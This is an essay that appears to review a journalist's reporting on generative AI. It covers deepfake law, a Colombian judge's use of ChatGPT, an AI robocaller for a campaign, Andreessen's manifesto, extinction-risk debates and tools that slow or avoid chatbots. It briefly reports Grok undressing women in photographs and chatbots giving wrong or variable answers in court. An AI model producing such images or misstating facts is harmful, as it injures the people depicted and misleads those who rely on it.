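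The Act gives victims the simpler removal that Goldberg had asked for in Rose's article. But Goldberg also wanted action against the apps that exist only to make these images, and against the app stores and search engines that lead people to them. The Act puts no duty on app makers, and it punishes people for publishing an image or threatening to, but not for creating one. The 48-hour limit is also long, given that the Swift images spread in less than a day. With a shorter limit, though, platforms would have less time to check reports and would delete more pictures without checking, since the Act protects them if they remove lawful ones in good faith.

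### Chatbots in a courtroom and a campaign

In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether an autistic child should be exempt from paying for medical appointments, therapy and transport. He asked ChatGPT legal questions, including whether an autistic minor is exempt from therapy fees, and copied its full answers into his ruling. Rose wrote in Motherboard that this was apparently the first court decision made with an AI text generator, or at least the first known one. Slashdot's *Judge Uses ChatGPT To Make Court Decision* quotes the report.

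Her main objection was that ChatGPT often gave biased or wrong answers because it builds sentences from probabilities without understanding them. Courthouse News' *Colombian judge uses ChatGPT in ruling* reports that an expert put the judge's questions to ChatGPT and got different answers. This can happen because a language model usually picks at random among the likelier next words, so two people who ask the same thing may get different replies. This variation is a serious problem in court, where two families with the same case should get the same result.

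Padilla said that he had used the program to save drafting time, had checked its answers, and had still made the decision himself. He also disclosed what he had done, which allowed others to test it. By contrast, a review described in Stanford Law School's *All rise for JudgeGPT* found that courts use AI "in ways that mostly fly under the radar". Daniel Ho, one of the reviewers, criticises judges who treat a chatbot as a neutral reference work on what words mean, when a company has trained and tuned it to answer in a certain way.

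Vice's list of Rose's articles includes one from December 2023 about "Ashley", an AI chatbot that telephoned voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania Democrat running for the House of Representatives. The article's summary describes Daniels's campaign as the first to use AI to seek a seat in Congress. Unlike a recording, a chatbot generates its answers during the call, so it can misstate a candidate's position, and the campaign might never find out. Voters may also not want the call, even if it is accurate. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as artificial under the federal law on robocalls, which generally requires consent for such calls to mobile phones.

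Vice's list, which starts in October 2023, has nothing by Rose about chatbots getting facts wrong. Apart from her report on Padilla, there is little evidence that chatbot errors were one of her main concerns.

### What better models change

The complaint about wrong answers is now the most dated. Language models can solve hard problems in mathematics and programming that were beyond ChatGPT in early 2023, but they can still fail at much simpler tasks, such as putting an appointment in a calendar. Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". A judge therefore can't assume that a model that answers a difficult question correctly will also get an easy one right.

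Small error rates also add up. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, someone who asks it ten questions has about a one in four chance of getting at least one wrong answer, with no indication of which one. A model would serve Padilla much better today than in 2023, but he would still have to check its answers.

The filters in Rose and Pearson's article also failed partly because models were less capable then. A more capable model is better at recognising a harmful request that someone has reworded, but whether it refuses depends on its owner. In January 2026 users of X had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, undress women in ordinary photographs, and xAI restricted the feature only after a public outcry. In 2023 Rose and Pearson had named Musk among those who dismissed worries about such tools as an invention of journalists.

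Better technology makes deepfakes worse, because a more realistic fake is more convincing to a victim's classmates or employer, and the woman in it has no more say than before. Better models don't resolve the complaint about scraping either. The people whose pictures LAION indexed could object even if every system built on those pictures worked perfectly, and so could an artist whose work helped train a program that now competes with her.

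Padilla's case would raise a question of accountability even if ChatGPT had made no mistakes. The child's family could appeal against a judge's reasoning, but they couldn't question the company whose program had supplied part of it. If Padilla hadn't disclosed using ChatGPT, they wouldn't have known it was involved.

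## The industry's promises and the case for refusing them

Rose's articles on generative AI are mostly about the harm it does. The people who finance it promise benefits that will outweigh that harm. One of the best known, Marc Andreessen, set out this promise in a 5,200-word manifesto on 16 October 2023. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in Facebook, Airbnb and Lyft. Vice published Rose's article about the manifesto the next day and lists her as its only author.

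### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on economic growth. He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that technology is the only source that can last. He wants markets to decide what to build, since buyers and sellers know things a central planner can't. He thinks AI can help with almost any problem, from car crashes to pandemics. Slowing it down would therefore lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

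Rose mostly responds with ridicule. In Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto*, she likens Andreessen to a student who has just read a first Ayn Rand novel. She mainly objects that he dismisses as lies harms that researchers have documented, including inequality and environmental damage. She also includes discrimination, which he didn't list, though he later writes that "Technology doesn't care about your ethnicity, race, religion, national origin, gender". The gender classifiers that were wrong about every non-binary person are good evidence against that claim.

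She also complains that he never explains what is wrong with ideas such as tech ethics and risk management. That is true of most of the ideas he attacks, but he does blame the precautionary principle for stopping the spread of nuclear power. Under that principle, people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe.

Rose's headline refers to the 56 "patron saints" whose work Andreessen recommends, many of them economists or inventors. She picks out Nick Land, a champion of the anti-democratic "Dark Enlightenment" movement, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the Futurist Manifesto in 1909 and co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto ten years later. Two names out of 56 would be weak evidence by themselves, but Andreessen also borrows from both men's writing. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, and his call for technology to be "a violent assault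 on the forces of the unknown" is Marinetti's line about poetry with one word changed. Rose doesn't mention either borrowing, though both would have strengthened her argument.

Andreessen names authoritarianism among his enemies, and sharing Marinetti's love of machines doesn't make him a fascist. Rose's point is more careful than her headline. She writes that there were other futurists, so picking Marinetti was a choice.

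Andreessen defends his position mainly by arguing that the public gets nearly all the benefit. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its economic value. If that held for AI, a company that made $2 billion from a product would have created about $98 billion of value for other people. He adds that companies selling bad products lose buyers and have to change or close.

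Both claims leave out people who never bought anything. A woman in a deepfake isn't a customer of the app that made it, and neither is someone whose photograph Clearview scraped a customer of Clearview, so they can't punish those companies by taking their business elsewhere. An average across many technologies also can't show that a particular one does more good than harm. Rose doesn't make this argument in the article, though her other reporting provides most of the examples for it. If delaying a useful system kills people, as Andreessen's murder charge assumes, then releasing a dangerous one too early does too, but he counts only the deaths from delay.

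Rose says the mainstream tech press repeated the manifesto "obediently and uncritically", but she gives no examples. Meyer (2023) called an earlier Andreessen essay a "screed" in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, published the same day as Rose's article.

### Extinction warnings and ethics teams

Rose has apparently never directly discussed whether AI could cause human extinction. She comes closest in the Andreessen article, which mentions "a recent letter warning of an apocalypse" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. She attributes the letter to "effective accelerationists", who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. She says the letter's remedy was to give "rich tech executives exactly what they want".

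She doesn't say which letter she means. The best-known one, from March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Few executives wanted a pause. A one-sentence statement from May 2023 fits a little better, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. But it said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and proposed no policy.

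Accelerationists were not behind either one. Andreessen lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he calls a "demoralization campaign" against technology. Rose groups accelerationism with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. All three have had rich supporters in Silicon Valley, but people who fear extinction usually want AI to slow down.

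Her examples of prominent believers show the confusion. Elon Musk signed the March letter, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruism, including its work on AI risk. To show the accelerationists' influence, she quotes the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose article for Wired was about effective altruism. The passage is good evidence that Rose distrusts rich men who predict the future of AI, but it doesn't show how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

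Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020. She said the company fired her, while Google said she resigned. Rose has written very little about what happened to such teams beyond the remark about Microsoft's layoffs in her article with Pearson. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had cut more jobs in responsible AI, Meta had disbanded a team of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, and Amazon had laid off the ethical AI unit at its streaming service Twitch. This wider pattern would have supported Rose, though it doesn't show how much influence those people had while they were employed.

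### Whether talk of extinction distracts

In the passage Rose quotes, Gebru asks people to stop thinking about "a hypothetical AGI apocalypse imagined by the privileged few" while companies release products that hurt marginalised groups now. Sasha Luccioni had similarly told Motherboard that the March letter was "essentially misdirection". She wanted laws on the transparency of training data instead.

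Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in PNAS. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described the harm it already does, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more.

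This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. It is weaker evidence about parliaments, because they have limited time for hearings.

AI safety researchers often reply that concern about AI isn't a fixed quantity, and that a politician alarmed by one danger may go on to regulate others. The laws passed since 2023 fit that reply fairly well. The European bans on untargeted face scraping and the American law on intimate deepfakes both came after the two letters. They might have come sooner if nobody had mentioned extinction, but Gebru and Luccioni would need to show that talk of extinction displaced a particular measure.

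### The charge of hype

In her March 2026 404 Media article *This Web Tool Sabotages AI Chatbots By Making Them Really, Really Slow*, Rose mocks the "wild proclamations" of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and others that language models will do people's jobs and raise their children.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI experts expected too little, and the public and "superforecasters", people with strong prediction records, were furthest off. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies were at $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most but still guessed that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a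 test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

On that record, someone who believed the executives' forecasts would have been closer to the truth than someone who dismissed them as hype. The record also counts against Rose's remark, in that same July, that the Silicon Valley experiment seems to be "on its last legs", since it plainly wasn't commercially. But people can pay for a product and dislike the company, and employers can buy software that their staff resent. Rose is also a little inconsistent about demand. She writes of AI features "that nobody wants", but her report on the chatbot-slowing tool is about people who want chatbots so much that their friends are worried.

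Andreessen promises more than high test scores and revenue. He predicts higher wages, cheaper goods and cures, and a model could solve every FrontierMath problem without any of them following. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast life changes. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be verified and more open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, for example, but not whether Padilla's ruling was fair to the child. Their position gives Rose a better basis for her scepticism than the claim that the technology doesn't work. They want to reform institutions, whereas her writing in 2025 and 2026 is mostly about what people can do without waiting for such reform.

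### Tools for refusing

In 404 Media's *The Digital Packrat Manifesto*, Rose defends keeping music, films and books as files on her own drives. She wrote it when Amazon stopped letting customers download Kindle books to a computer. Under a legal principle called exhaustion, a company that sells a DVD can't stop the buyer from reselling it or giving it away. The principle doesn't apply to streaming because nobody buys a copy. Digital rights management, or DRM, has a similar effect on downloads by locking the file to one company's platform.

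Owning files has an immediate benefit. Netflix dropped a collection of 19 Palestinian films in October 2024, and Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles. Neither company can delete files from Rose's hard drives. Keeping them takes time and storage and carries some legal risk, which Rose doesn't discuss. American law generally forbids people from breaking a film's copy protection, even if they own the disc.

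Rose also doesn't say why it is acceptable for her to copy things without permission but not for AI developers. She could answer that a person listening to an album at home doesn't compete with the musician who made it. She says musicians in her own circle are proud when people download their work for free.

Her April 2026 article for 404 Media, *A 'Self-Doxing' Rave Helps Trans People Stay Safe Online*, describes a workshop for trans people at a club in Queens, New York. Doxing means publishing someone's private details, and participants searched for their own before a harasser could. They used PimEyes, which searches for other pictures of the same face online, and haveibeenpwned, which shows whether an account has appeared in a data breach. Many were looking for their deadnames, the names they had before transition. They then asked websites to delete what they found, or signed up for a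 service such as DeleteMe that sends the requests for them. Imani Thompson, the security trainer who ran the workshop, also told people to take down public appeals for money once they had what they needed, because the appeals can reveal a person's face, location and transition status.

A trans woman who does all this is harder to find even if nobody else does it. But she can't delete copies that other people have already made. The Wilmington researchers' link still led to videos that their owners had removed from YouTube. She can't delete official records either. Rose describes a new Kansas law that put about 300 trans people's identity documents at risk, and a request to a data broker wouldn't help them.

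Slop Evader, a browser extension by the artist Tega Brain, helps people avoid "slop", or low-quality AI-generated material. It limits searches to results from before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It’s 2022*. The extension covers seven sites, including YouTube, Reddit and the parenting forum Mumsnet, according to Slashdot's *Browser Extension 'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It's 2022*, which quotes more of Rose's report. It might help someone looking for old advice on a baby's rash, but it would miss last week's product recall. It can also let through some AI-generated text, because language models were producing text before ChatGPT.

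In March 2026, Rose reported on Sam Lavigne's Slow LLM, which makes chatbots seem unbearably slow. Browsers retrieve a chatbot's replies with a JavaScript function called Fetch. Lavigne's browser extension replaces that function with one that stretches each reply over a long time, while the chatbot itself runs as usual. The extension works on ChatGPT and Claude. A second version, which also covers Grok and Gemini, slows replies for everyone on a network once someone changes the router's DNS server, the service that looks up website addresses. Lavigne warns that using a stranger's DNS server is risky and recommends running one's own.

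Lavigne hopes the delay will make people think about what they are forgetting how to do. He offers no evidence that it does, and an impatient user of the extension could switch to Gemini. He also used Claude to write some of the code, until the tool began working and he had to finish alone. *SLOW LLM*, the project's website, invites people to install the extension on "the computer of a loved one", and Rose points out that the victim might never know. She enjoys the joke and passes over the fact that the software would change what someone can do without asking them. She would probably notice that problem if a company were responsible.

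Few people use either tool. The Chrome Web Store listed 10,000 users for Tega's *Slop Evader* in February 2026, and its Firefox page listed 5,162 in May. The Firefox page for Lavigne's *SLOW LLM* listed three in August. No AI company would notice losing that many customers. Rose herself expects few readers to give up Spotify, admits to sharing a YouTube Premium account, and writes that refusing slop "will need to be a group effort".

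### Organising

In "You Can't Post Your Way Out of Fascism", from early February 2025, Rose had explained what she meant by group effort. She argues that authoritarian politicians produce a flood of absurd claims to exhaust people, and don't much care whether anyone believes them. Angry replies spread the claims further and leave the people who write them feeling that they have acted. She cites research that found viral outrage makes collective action less effective.

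Rose recommends joining neighbours who already work together. In New York she saw groups handing out winter clothes and preparing to defend migrants from immigration raids. In Los Angeles, residents brought supplies to people who had lost their homes to wildfires. Some of these groups used messaging apps, but they hadn't formed because of the apps, and some organisers had been doing this work for decades. Rose also points to an opponent, Moms for Liberty, which campaigns to ban books by LGBTQ authors and others and gained power one school board at a time. This is her most useful example because anyone can count the school board seats. Her advice is less useful to readers whose town has no such network, and she doesn't explain how to start one.

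The most disruptive tactic in the essay is a protest that blocked a Los Angeles motorway. The summary of her Final Fantasy essay on Aftermath goes further, describing militant resistance as sometimes "morally correct", though that lesson comes from a video game.

Tim Bray, a software developer, liked her account of people defending migrants but replied in *Posting and Fascism* that an opposition would be hard to build without a lot of posting. He argued that where people post matters even more than what they post. He had come across her essay "on a hundred channels", so presumably her argument against posting spread largely through other people's posts.

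The organisers of the Summer of Ludd, the New York festival whose mock trial of OpenAI Rose attended in 2026, tried to run it without social media. Rose's report for 404 Media describes posters, paper guides in bookshops, a telephone line giving each day's programme, and a ban on turning anything journalists recorded into short videos. In a manifesto available only on paper, the organisers argue that people learn what they can do without a phone by taking part in something free and unpredictable. About a hundred people joined the march. In a less favourable account, the Free Press's reporter described having to register online for the festival's conference and finding people in the lobby looking at their phones.

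Rose has doubts of her own. On the way home from the organisers' press conference, she photographed an advertisement for second-hand electronics that read "AB > AI" beside a picture of a Game Boy. She posted it to Bluesky "almost reflexively" and woke to thousands of responses. It made her wonder whether companies would use dislike of AI to sell old gadgets. It is to her credit that she included the episode, since she had told readers to log off nearly a year and a half earlier.

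She also asks how a movement can grow without the usual means of reaching people. Bucky, one of the organisers, told the crowd that hundreds of thousands filled Cairo's Tahrir Square because a million people lived within ten miles of it. But those people had lived there long before the 2011 revolution, so living nearby can't explain why they came when they did. They still had to hear about the protests, whether from a neighbour or from Facebook.

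Most of the organising that Rose praises has nothing to do with AI. When people in her reporting have organised against a use of AI, they have had a specific target. K-pop fans confronted other fans who made sexual deepfakes, and more than 1,000 academics and technologists asked Springer not to print one paper. Springer could agree to that request, but it is hard to say what OpenAI would have to do to satisfy a crowd stamping on a cardboard phone. The Springer campaign, which Rose counted as a success, also gathered much of its support online.
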